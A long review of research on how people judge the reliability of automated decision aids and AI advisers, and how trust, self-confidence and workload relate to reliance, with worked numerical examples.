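Matching makes more sense if people can tell some of the true alarms from the false ones. If 80% of alarms are true, a nurse who answers 80% of them appears to be matching, but she may be picking out the true ones, in which case her decisions are excellent. It therefore matters how much people gain from their own information. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley compared people who had a 93% reliable aid with seven statistical models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgements. They did this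 because operators often perform below the level that ideal combination would allow.

Most people would come close to their best possible accuracy by following a 93% reliable aid nearly every time. Suppose a user is right 80% of the time unaided, makes errors unrelated to the aid's, and has evidence with the bell-shaped spread that signal detection models usually assume. If this user made the best possible use of the aid's yes-or-no verdicts, they would be right about 94% of the time and would contradict the aid in only about one case in forty. Contradicting it at random in 7% of cases would lower accuracy to about 87%.

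Du and colleagues come close to recommending matching themselves. They describe leaving 91% and 84% of silences unchecked as near the optimum, because the silences were correct 97% and 92% of the time. But checking a random 3% of silences would catch only about 3% of the missed threats. Their scoring rules allow a better benchmark, which is the average gain in detection points from looking at the photographs. A rough estimate of that gain can assume that a report takes one second without looking and three seconds with a look.

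| | Worse detector | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| After "Danger" | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| After silence | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A student should look whenever the gain from looking exceeds the tracking points lost by looking away, and otherwise should not look. By this rule, students had little reason to check when a detector was silent, but good reason to check alerts from the worse detector. Students who knew how often its alerts were right accepted only 18% of them without looking. Du and colleagues regard this as far too much checking, but it was sound unless students lost nearly two tracking points each time they looked.

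### Stated accuracy and AI advice

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), Alufaisan and colleagues (2021) and He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) studied how an AI model's accuracy affects its users. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, cite these studies as evidence that higher stated and observed accuracy reliably increase reliance.

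People may struggle to use a reliability figure because they don't know what a percentage means in practice. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) includes work on explaining a loan-prediction system's accuracy by analogy. An analogy might compare the system with a weather forecaster who is right equally often. This could backfire if the user has a low opinion of weather forecasters, and a follow-up study examined how trust in the analogy's subject affects the result. From the dissertation's experiments, He concludes that misjudging an AI system's competence can lead to over-reliance, while misjudging one's own can lead to under-reliance. An analogy for the system's accuracy can correct only the first misjudgement, because it contains no information about the user's competence.

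Loconte and colleagues found this difficulty in an experiment on lie detection. Their 373 participants each judged ten short accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident, some of which contained lies. A fictitious AI model rated each account on a scale from deceptive to truthful, and participants then gave their own rating on the same scale. For some participants the model was 54% accurate, barely better than chance, and for others it was 89% accurate. The stated and actual accuracy changed together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. But people are so bad at spotting lies that they could hardly have worked out the model's accuracy from ten accounts, so the stated figure probably accounts for most of any difference in trust between the groups.

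Stated accuracy had only a small effect on how closely participants followed the model. When the model classified an account as deceptive, participants moved the rating towards "truthful" by an average of 22 points out of 100 if the model's stated accuracy was 54%, and by 17 points if it was 89%. When the model classified an account as truthful, they moved the rating towards "deceptive" by 8 points and 3 points respectively. An extra 35 percentage points of accuracy thus brought participants about 5 points closer to the model. The classification itself made a larger difference, as participants stayed about 14 points closer to the model when it classified an account as truthful than when it classified one as deceptive.

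The effect may be smaller still outside the laboratory, because the results cover only people who remembered the figure. After the task, participants had to pick the model's accuracy from six options, and the researchers excluded the 52 who got it wrong, about one in eight of those who had passed an earlier attention check.

Participants rated themselves against the model on a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (they are better), but did not fill in a trust questionnaire. The average was 6.5 with the 54% model and 6.0 with the 89% model. Even people with the highly accurate model tended slightly to think they were better, although research has found that untrained people detect lies at about chance. Those who rated themselves more highly also departed further from the model's verdicts.

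This confidence made them less accurate. Loconte and colleagues measured performance by how well the ratings separated truthful accounts from deceptive ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The 89% model scored 0.90 on its own, and the people it advised scored 0.76. The 54% model scored 0.54 and the people it advised scored 0.57, a difference that was not statistically significant.

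## How watching a system fail changes its perceived reliability

Users take a system's stated reliability as a starting estimate and revise it once they see the system at work. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach found that the effect of a stated accuracy figure could change with the accuracy people later observed. Perceived reliability often ends up lower than observed reliability, and it depends on which errors people saw and when, so people are not simply counting right and wrong answers.

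Even people who count a system's errors accurately can get misleading evidence early on. Suppose a soldier detector is right 90% of the time in the long run. About 13% of the students who use it will see four or more errors in their first twenty photographs. These students will observe a reliability of 80% or less, which gives them fair grounds for doubting the experimenter's claim of 90%.

### Counting successes and failures

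One way to combine a stated figure with experience is to treat the figure as a number of past cases and then keep counting. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a model of this kind for trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two running totals, α for successes and β for failures. Together they define a beta distribution, a probability curve over the values between 0 and 1, and the predicted rating is the mean of that curve:

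predicted trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight wₛ to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. The starting values of α and β represent the person's opinion before the first case. Guo and Yang applied the model to trust, but the same arithmetic works for estimates of reliability.

Take a user who hears that an aid is 90% reliable and believes it as firmly as if the figure came from ten observations of their own. For this user α starts at 9 and β at 1. The aid then gets eight cases right and two wrong. If successes and failures each count once, the new estimate is

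(9 + 8) / (9 + 8 + 1 + 2) = 17/20 = 85%

which lies halfway between the stated 90% and the observed 80%. If each failure counts three times, it is

(9 + 8) / (9 + 8 + 1 + 6) = 17/24 ≈ 71%

which is lower than both. These weights are illustrative, and so is the firmness of the initial belief. With equal weights, a user who believed the 90% as firmly as a hundred observations would still put the aid at 89% after the same ten cases, while one who gave it the weight of a single observation would already be down to 81%.

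Failures can move an estimate sharply even if the user gives them no extra weight. From the same starting point of 9 and 1, a success raises the estimate from 90% to 90.9%, while a failure lowers it to 81.8%. The failure moves it nine times as far because someone who expects success learns little from seeing it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists "negativity bias", the stronger effect of failures, among the established properties of trust in automation. But a bigger drop after failures than rise after successes doesn't prove that people judge the aid unfairly, which would require w_f to be larger than wₛ.

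Guo and Yang estimated the weights of successes and failures from the trust ratings of 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in their images. The drones' threat alerts were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, failures had a larger weight than successes.

Over many cases the starting totals stop mattering. If the aid's true reliability is r, the predicted rating settles at

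r·wₛ / (r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f)

This equals r only if the weights are equal. The table applies the formula to reliability estimates, again with illustrative weights.

| True reliability | Failures count once | Failures count twice | Failures count three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 54% | 44% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 57% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 75% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

More experience would not correct these underestimates, because users give every new failure the same extra weight as the old ones. The underestimates are large for aids that are 70% to 90% reliable, which are common in experiments, and small for an aid that rarely fails.

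The model's predictions missed the actual ratings by about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two earlier models. To make these predictions, the model used each person's first ten ratings and then a new rating every ten trials. When it received a new rating only every 25 trials, the typical error rose to 0.085. The model also worked much better for some people than for others. Guo and Yang call the people it described well "Bayesian decision makers". The others were "oscillators", whose ratings swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four of the 39 participants reported almost no trust throughout. Neither a stated reliability figure nor a good record seems to make much difference to disbelievers. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also found three types and used participants' characteristics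 to predict who belonged to which.

### When the errors happen

In the beta model, the order of successes and failures has no effect on where the estimate ends up. Psychologists who study learning often use a different rule, the delta rule, in which recent cases count for more:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and k is the learning rate. For example, if a user again starts at 90% and sees eight successes and two failures, with k set to 0.1, the user's estimate of reliability ends at 88% when both failures come first and 78% when they come last. The beta model with equal weights gives 85% in either order.

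*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) varied when an automated warning system made errors. Participants steered a simulated agricultural vehicle by hand while the system warned them of obstacles, and its errors were either spread throughout the session or confined to the first or second half. Participants trusted the system less and gave lower estimates of its reliability when the errors were more recent. The delta rule predicts this effect, which a simple count can't explain.

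*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* compares eight models using estimates from 240 students in three experiments. The students classified vessels on a sea map, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and then learned the correct answer. After each vessel, they estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, a counting model with equal weights best described no more than 9% in any condition.

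A version of the delta rule with two learning rates did best overall and in seven of the eight conditions, including the only one in which the aid's reliability never changed. In this model, people keep two estimates of the aid's reliability, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. They normally report the slow estimate, but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than some threshold, for example after a run of surprising errors. Students differed a great deal, however. A model with no learning best described between 7% and 47% of those with a clear result, depending on the condition.

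Giving recent errors more weight can be sensible when users are judging the next case, as these students were. If the aid may have got worse, its last ten cases are more informative than its first ten. A driver whose obstacle warnings have all been wrong in the past half hour has good reason to doubt the next one, even if the system made no errors in the morning. But the extra weight is a mistake when an experimenter asks how often the aid has been right over the whole session.

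A period of low reliability can also have lasting effects. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports two of the vessel experiments. In one, the instructions put the aid's historical reliability at 90%. The aid performed at that level for the first 40 vessels, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40, and returned to 90% for the last 80. The drop lowered students' estimates of its reliability even after the aid had recovered, despite the stated 90% and the 40 early cases that confirmed it.

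Averaging would produce some of that lasting effect. An aid that fell to 30% was right on 75% of all 160 vessels, so a student who counted every vessel equally would still estimate 75% at the end. A student who followed the single delta rule with k at 0.1 would have almost forgotten the bad spell after 40 good vessels, because the old estimate would by then carry less than 2% of the weight. The students seem to have reacted strongly to the latest case while also remembering earlier ones for a long time, which is presumably why the model with a fast and a slow estimate suited them.

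Changes in reliability may also affect how closely people watch. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's flight-simulation experiment, people monitored the automation better when its reliability alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% than when it stayed at either level. If monitoring depended only on average perceived reliability, the group with alternating reliability should have performed between the other two, because its average was about 72%. Apparently the changes kept people checking. One possible reason, based on the learning models, is that a new failure barely changes an estimate after a long steady record. After 85 successes and 15 failures, one more failure lowers an equal-weight estimate by less than one percentage point. But monitoring may not reflect perceived reliability, because an operator busy with two other tasks may stop looking without having formed any estimate.

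### Errors on easy cases

People also judge an aid by whether it fails on easy or difficult cases. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had participants search for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both difficult and easy trials, producing either misses or false alarms. In both experiments, participants who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they had the most to gain from help. They became more willing to report a target on weak evidence and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

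This reaction would make more sense if the aid were a person, because different things can be hard for machines and people. A colleague who overlooks a soldier standing in the open will probably overlook one behind a bush. But a detector that relies on contrast could miss a soldier in the open whose uniform matches the sand, and find one half hidden against dark leaves. A machine's error on a case people find easy is therefore weaker evidence about difficult cases than it seems, and explaining the error might soften its effect for that reason.

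Errors on easy cases are also easier to notice. Without feedback, users can only count an error if they can tell what the right answer was. Suppose two aids each make 20 errors in 100 cases, one only on easy cases and the other only on hard ones. A user who recognises 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones will count 18 errors for the first aid and 6 for the second. If the user never mistakes a correct verdict for an error, the aids will seem 82% and 94% reliable, although both are 80% reliable. On this account, people overestimate aids whose errors they can't see as well as underestimating aids with obvious errors, and overestimating may be the more dangerous mistake.

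In a simulated search-and-rescue task, Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, found that after a teammate made an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with its next recommendation if they thought the teammate was human than if they thought it was a robot. This is the opposite of what some researchers expect, which is that people are especially harsh on machines that make obvious errors. The result concerns agreement, not estimates of reliability, so participants may have lowered their opinion of the robot as much as their opinion of the human while still finding the robot useful.

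Ross also found that when participants worked with two aids of different reliability, each aid's reliability affected how reliable the other seemed. The size and direction of the effect depended on whether the pair consisted of two humans, two similar robots or two different robots. In the process-control studies that Lee and See reviewed, by contrast, a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar, independent controllers. It may be easier for plant operators to judge pumps separately than for searchers to do so with two teammates who give the same kind of advice.

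### Misses and false alarms

Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, and Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, linked false alarms to lower compliance and misses to lower reliance on the system's silence. Patton also reports this pattern. Operators may have noticed more of the false alarms than of the misses, because a false alarm interrupts the operator's work and a miss can go unnoticed.

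Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested this by making misses and false alarms equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to one or the other. Both kinds of unreliable aid lowered trust by similar amounts, but people still complied more often with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone aid when it was silent.

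So one trust rating can hide two separate judgements, one about an aid's alarms and one about its silences. People who judged the two separately would behave exactly as these participants did and still rate both aids equally low overall. This fits Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman's view that trust is a probability for a given situation, if the situation includes what the aid has just signalled. A question about overall perceived reliability is therefore too coarse to predict what a user will do when the alarm sounds.

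It is less clear how far the equal loss of trust generalises to more reliable systems. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, calls the error rates of about 30% in earlier experiments unrealistically high. Someone who sees only one error in a month has little chance to learn whether the aid is more prone to misses or to false alarms.

### Why reliable aids seem less reliable than they are

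*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* says that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, citing work by Wiegmann and colleagues. Wiegmann's 2001 experiment with Rich and Zhang is the standard reference for this finding. The paper suggests that users start with a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines do not make mistakes.

If people judge reliability by counting successes and failures, high expectations alone can't make them underestimate an aid. The students in the soldier task expected 93% reliability from a computer and 77% from a fellow student. Suppose each expectation carries the weight of ten observations, and both aids then get eight cases right and two wrong. Counting gives 86.5% for the computer and 78.5% for the student, so the computer still looks better. For it to look worse, its failures would have to count slightly more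 than twice as much as the student's. The schema therefore explains underestimation only if people who expect perfection also give each error more weight.

Some underestimation may come from the response scale. An estimate for a 95% reliable aid can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low, so careless answers will pull the average down. In the vessel experiments, the slider for entering an estimate started at 50%, which may also have pulled estimates towards the middle. To tell these effects apart from a tendency to overweight failures, experimenters could also test less reliable aids. If people count each failure three times, they should rate a 60% reliable aid at about 33%. If their answers are just noisy, the average should stay much closer to 60%.

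People who are slow to learn how reliable an aid is could also appear to underestimate it. In Hutchinson and colleagues' experiments, people's estimates did not match the aid's reliability even before it changed, and they lagged behind it afterwards. Such a lag makes people underestimate an aid that has just improved and overestimate one that has just got worse. The lasting effect of a bad spell works in only one direction, so it is better evidence that people judge reliable aids too harshly.

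Perceived reliability can fall even when observed reliability stays the same. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), 107 online workers reviewed the output of a simulated face detector. The detector was right on 80% of the 30 images in each of three rounds. After each round, participants estimated its accuracy in that round without counting. Their estimates were lower in the third round than in the first, though the effect was small. Honeycutt and colleagues think repeatedly seeing blatant mistakes made people more distrustful.

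Some participants only marked each image as right or wrong, while others also had to correct the errors by deleting boxes around objects that were not faces and drawing boxes around missed faces. Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that correcting errors lowers both perceived accuracy and trust, because people remember the errors they have spent time on. The experiment supports this only weakly. People who corrected errors were more inclined to say that the system had got worse over the session, but correction had no significant effect on their accuracy estimates (reported p = 0.050) or trust ratings. The data for two of the four groups also came from the researchers' earlier study, which had reported the effect, so the new experiment is only partly an independent check.

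By contrast, participants who reviewed a system that sorted textbook passages into computer science and history thought it became more accurate, although it was also right 80% of the time in every round. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity, since there is no single correct answer to which words best reveal a passage's topic. Mistakes can also be easier to recognize in photographs than in passages. A wrong box around a dog is obvious at a glance, but a reader may see some reason to file a paragraph about "architecture" under history.

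## How well trust predicts reliance

People who think an aid is less reliable usually trust it less. Designers often assume that lower trust leads people to use it less. If so, a trust questionnaire could identify the operators who are about to start ignoring an alarm. Patton tested this assumption by collecting published correlations between people's trust ratings and their observed reliance, defined broadly to include compliance.

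Ten papers provided 25 correlations between trust and reliance. They ranged from -0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% (0.15²) of the variation in reliance. In a random pair of users, the one who trusts the aid more will also rely on it more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

The average correlation is imprecise. Patton reports it as a weighted mean of 0.15 but also as 0.13, and weighting the listed correlations by number of participants gives 0.165. About half of that weight comes from one paper by Chien and colleagues, which contributed five of the 25 correlations. Three of those five come from groups of 120 people, and the other two come from 360 people, the total of the three groups, so some participants are probably counted more than once. Without this paper, the weighted average is 0.10.

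The extremes of the range come from very small samples. The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from six participants in Muir and Moray's second process-control experiment, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.24 to 0.97. Another correlation in the same paper, also based on six people, was -0.16. The lowest value, -0.23, comes from 18 people in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiments.

The average may also be biased in either direction. Patton had to leave out many papers because they reported too few statistics. One included paper reported its significant correlation of 0.31 but not its non-significant one, which probably makes the average slightly too high. Imprecise measurement makes the average too low. If 30% of the variation in both trust ratings and reliance scores were random error, a true correlation of 0.21 would appear as 0.15. But even 0.21 is much too low for researchers to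 use one measure in place of the other.

Some researchers infer trust from reliance alone. Patton's examples include *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, in which Spain and Bliss told 41 students that their target detector was either highly advanced or obsolete. When the images were poor and the detector was 75% confident, students with the "advanced" detector reported a target on about 20 of 24 trials, and those with the "obsolete" one on about 18. Spain and Bliss call this an effect on trust behaviour but did not ask the students about trust. The students may simply have inferred that an advanced detector would be right more often.

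Patton found a stronger relationship between trust and visual monitoring. People who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of -0.31, and Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The evidence is thin, because the average covers three correlations from two papers, which had 35 and six participants. The average also leaves out a study of 45 people in which those who trusted the aid more also looked up more additional information (a correlation of 0.35). Patton excluded that study because its participants had to click to see the information, which takes more effort than a glance. Including it weakens the average correlation to -0.14.

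### Improving an aid versus comparing its users

Patton also reviewed experiments that varied how reliable the aid was and found that trust and reliance consistently rose together. In a later version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) found that higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased reliance. The correlation between trust and reliance across people was again quite low.

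These findings are compatible, as the invented example below shows. Four students use a 70% reliable aid and then a 90% reliable one. Trust is measured from 0 to 100, and reliance is the share of the aid's verdicts that the student follows.

| Student | Trust in 70% aid | Reliance on 70% aid | Trust in 90% aid | Reliance on 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 50% | 60 | 60% |
| Ben | 40 | 70% | 60 | 80% |
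| Carla | 60 | 50% | 80 | 60% |
| David | 60 | 70% | 80 | 80% |
| Average | 50 | 60% | 70 | 70% |

Every student trusts the better aid more and relies on it more. But among students using the same aid, trust doesn't predict reliance. Carla trusts both aids more than Ann does but follows them just as often, so the correlation between trust and reliance is zero for each aid. If a researcher pooled the results for both aids, the correlation would be 0.32, and it would be higher if the aids differed more in reliability. The size of a pooled correlation therefore depends partly on which aids the experimenter chose.

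Real people could differ in this way because one person's 60 on a trust scale means the same as another's 40, or because they differ in how good they think they are at the task. The low correlation may not matter much to a designer, since improving the aid should still raise both trust and reliance. It matters more to a supervisor who wants to know which operators will ignore the next alarm, because a trust questionnaire will help little with that.

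The finding that trust rises twice as fast as reliance is harder to interpret. Comparing the two rates requires a common scale, and there is no obvious reason to equate ten points on a trust scale with following ten more verdicts in a hundred. Reliance also responds substantially to reliability. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from earlier experiments on how often people accept an aid's output without checking it. The more often an aid's alerts were right, the more often people acted on them unchecked, with a slope of 0.74. The same was true when the aid stayed silent, with a slope of 0.89. If both scales are in percentage points, each extra 10 points of accuracy raised unchecked acceptance by about 7 to 9 points.

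### Whether reliability works through trust

If a more reliable aid increases both trust and reliance, people may rely on it more because they trust it more, or trust and reliance may respond to reliability separately. Mediation analysis tries to distinguish these possibilities by multiplying the effect of reliability on trust by the relationship between trust and reliance when reliability is held constant. Suppose that raising reliability from 60% to 90% increases trust by 20 points, and each extra point of trust goes with half a point more agreement with the aid. Then trust accounts for 10 points of the increase in agreement. If agreement rises by 25 points in total, the other 15 have some other cause, and trust is a partial mediator.

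The low correlations in Patton's review limit how much mediation there can be, because little of the effect of reliability can run through trust if trust hardly predicts reliance among people using the same aid. An analysis comparing the four students above with one another would find no mediation, but it could be wrong. Each student's growing trust might have caused their growing reliance, with differences in self-confidence between students hiding the connection.

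*Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) tested mediation in a simulated chemical plant. The 56 participants processed orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, and participants could not check them. After practising on 100 containers with feedback, they estimated how often the alarms had been right.

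Perceived reliability predicted behaviour well. Its correlation with the share of alarms people answered was 0.65. Trust had a correlation of 0.30 with perceived reliability and 0.35 with answering alarms. If perceived reliability affected behaviour only through trust, its correlation with answering should have been about 0.1 (0.30 × 0.35). Wiczorek and Manzey found no mediation by trust, and their three correlations imply that trust mediated less than a tenth of the association. The link between belief and reliance was much clearer here than in Wang and colleagues' combat identification experiment, where the correlation was weak.

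Participants' behaviour can be explained without reference to trust. They gained two points for a correct decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one, so answering an alarm was the better choice if it was more likely to be true than false. Participants whose alarms were 70% or 90% reliable answered more than 90% of them. Those with less reliable alarms answered roughly the share they believed to be true, a strategy called probability matching, which lost them points.

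Oddly, however, trust ratings were lowest when half of the alarms were true, and somewhat higher when only 10% were. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that participants were rating predictability, since an alarm that is nearly always false is predictable. They also point out that participants could not learn how the system worked, and such knowledge may normally contribute to trust. Because the relationship between reliability and trust was U-shaped, a linear analysis may understate the importance of trust. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can act directly on an estimate of reliability than that trust has no influence.

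Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, found more support for trust. Their 44 participants flew a flight simulator and responded to a signalling system that was 90% reliable at some times and 60% at others. Its errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. The researchers measured trust halfway through the session, so that the measurement came before the behaviour that trust was supposed to explain. Chancey (2013) notes in the thesis version that several recent studies that also measured trust before the behaviour had failed to find mediation.

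This time trust partially mediated the effect of reliability on how often participants agreed with the system, but not on how quickly they reacted. Trust also did not explain any effect of the type of error on either measure. Chancey and colleagues advise practitioners to look for other predictors of how operators respond, because these may be more useful than trust.

People have to choose how to respond to an alarm, but they can easily accept silence without deciding anything. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, argue that trust can mediate behaviour only if people face a noticeable choice and stand to lose something by relying on the system. They tested this with a similar flight task on 88 people, split evenly between high-risk and low-risk groups. A higher rate of false alarms reduced compliance, and trust mediated this effect. A higher rate of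 misses reduced reliance on the system's silence, but the statistical evidence favoured no mediation by trust, which is a stronger result than failing to detect mediation.

Participants rated their trust separately for the system's performance, process and purpose, Lee and See's three bases of trust. In the high-risk group, trust in the system's purpose mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, and trust in its process mediated an effect of false alarms on reliance. Neither held in the low-risk group. The reliance result is odd because the rate of false alarms had no overall effect on reliance. An indirect effect can exist without an overall one if something else cancels it out, but the result could also be due to chance, since three bases of trust, two behaviours and two levels of risk give 12 possible paths for false alarms alone. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*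 (Chancey, 2016), the dissertation on this experiment, reports a chain of effects that began with trust in the system's performance and continued through the other two bases.

Risk plausibly matters, and if it does, the correlations in Patton's review may be weak partly because participants in most experiments have little to lose. But the mediation experiments provide no evidence that trust accounts for all or even most of the effect of reliability on behaviour.

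### When reliance changes and trust does not

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, appear to have found that reliance followed reliability while trust stayed flat. Eighty online workers judged whether images of blue and orange squares, split 51 to 49, were mostly blue or mostly orange. They answered, saw an automated recommendation, and answered again. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 images for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust every ten images and received no feedback on their answers.

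Trust did not change significantly in either group. But when the aid disagreed with their first answer, people whose aid was improving switched to its answer more often over time, by about 10 percentage points, while people whose aid was getting worse switched less often, by about 15. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

This could happen even if participants didn't notice how reliable the aid was. Suppose someone feels sure about 60% of the images and is right on 90% of those, but guesses on the rest and gets half of them right. When the aid disagrees, this person always switches after a guess and never switches when sure. A 50% reliable aid disagrees with sure answers as often as with guesses, so 40% of the disagreements follow a guess and the person switches in 40% of them. A perfect aid disagrees only with wrong answers, which are mostly guesses,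 so the person switches in about 77% of the disagreements. Measured reliance nearly doubles, although the person's trust and rule for switching stay the same. Holland and colleagues' result therefore doesn't establish that people responded to reliability without trusting the aid more.

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, a later experiment, participants' trust depended on how reliable the aid was at the start and did not follow later changes in its reliability, even though they received immediate feedback. Their performance did follow the aid's reliability.

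### Confidence in one's own ability

Trust may predict reliance poorly between people partly because people weigh it against their confidence in doing the task themselves. In Lee and Moray's 1994 experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, operators generally used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in controlling the plant by hand, as the relative-trust model predicts. This could also explain the negative correlations in Lee and Moray's 1992 paper. For example, an operator with trust of 80 and self-confidence of 90 would choose manual control, while one with trust of 60 and self-confidence of 50 would choose the automation despite trusting it less.

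Patton's own experiments had similar results. In a simulated warehouse task, people used optional automation more if they had high trust and low self-confidence. Making the task harder did not affect use, but it didn't lower self-confidence either, so people's trust relative to their self-confidence stayed much the same. Use had the same relationship with trust and self-confidence in another task, where people looked for hostile ships.

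Self-confidence can be a poor guide to ability. Patton cites a study by Riley in which people's accuracy without help had no correlation with how much they used the automation, and other studies in which people were overconfident, particularly on difficult tasks. Self-confidence may also depend on whether people start by doing the task by hand or with the automation. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh found that operators were more self-confident if they did the task by hand first, which should make them use the automation less. De Vries and colleagues found that trust exceeded self-confidence by a smaller margin if people started with the automation, which should also reduce use. Patton presents these findings as similar, but they seem to support opposite orders of training.

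Drzakowski (2005), which has the largest single sample in this literature on optional automation, had 253 students search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with the option of using an automatic screener. Those who trusted the screener more, and had warmer feelings towards it, used it more. Students' belief in their own ability did not significantly predict use, alone or in combination with trust, and neither did the wish to reduce mental effort. Lee and Moray studied far fewer people but could follow the same operators as their trust and self-confidence changed over time. A student's general belief that he is good at such tasks may also matter less than his confidence when deciding whether to hand over the task.

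### Workload

A harder task can increase people's reliance on an aid while reducing their trust in it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that people may depend more on an aid when a task seems difficult, and may even accept its verdict when they could judge better without it. But the aid is also likely to make more mistakes on difficult cases, and if people notice these, they will trust it less. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* adds that people often choose to rely on a flawed aid to save effort for other tasks. Their performance may suffer, since using an aid that is less than about 70–75% reliable can be worse than using none.

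The three workload experiments in Patton's review do not show a consistent pattern. In one, people with a heavier workload trusted the automation more and complied with it more, but relied on it less when it gave no alert. Another showed no effect on trust or reliance, though people looked at the automated task less. In the third, people looked at the task less and also trusted the automation less. Looking at an automated task less often is therefore an unreliable sign of trust when people are busy, even if the two are correlated under ordinary conditions.

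Perceived workload may affect reliance more than the objective difficulty of a task does. When Patton used four levels of difficulty in the ship-detection task, people's use of the automation differed only between the easiest and the hardest levels. In another experiment with the same task, perceived workload and changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence both influenced how much people used the automation.

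*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested trust and workload together in 17 US Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes on a flight simulator, tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to the automation whenever they liked, and the simulator also prompted them to do so if their performance dropped too far. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

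Neither the aviators' general willingness to trust automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how long they left the automation on. Its reliability made no significant difference either. The task did matter, as aviators switched the automation on unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not.

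The lack of a detectable effect is weak evidence that trust doesn't matter, because 17 people are far too few to detect a small effect. A study needs about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. Ranes and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with both Patton's average and no relationship. The large differences between tasks are more convincing, because the same people used the automation for one task and not for another.

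Five minutes may also have been too short for the aviators to notice whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable. An earlier study at the same Army laboratory, Wilson, Long and colleagues' *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tried to create different levels of trust by giving 22 drone operators a target identification system that was either 90% or 70% accurate, but found no clear difference in trust between the groups. Over ten verdicts, an operator will on average see only two more errors from the less accurate system.

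Ranes and colleagues also found that automation stayed on longer when aviators had switched it on themselves than when they had accepted a prompt. They take this as a sign that control over the decision matters, and recommend designs that support operators' autonomy. But the aviators may have switched it on themselves for the tasks they most wanted to hand over, in which case removing the prompts would change little.

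### Turning down a better aid

The wish for control would help to explain why people reject an aid they know is better, as most students did in Dzindolet and colleagues' coupon version of the soldier task. But the students had little to lose, since only ten photographs counted, at $0.50 each. A student who was right 80% of the time would have lost an average of 1.5 correct answers, or $0.75 in cafeteria coupons, by rejecting an aid that was right 95% of the time. Many people would give up that much to be judged on their own work. These experiments are good evidence that people can accept that an aid is better and still decline to use it, but operators would probably do so less often when a mistake has serious consequences.

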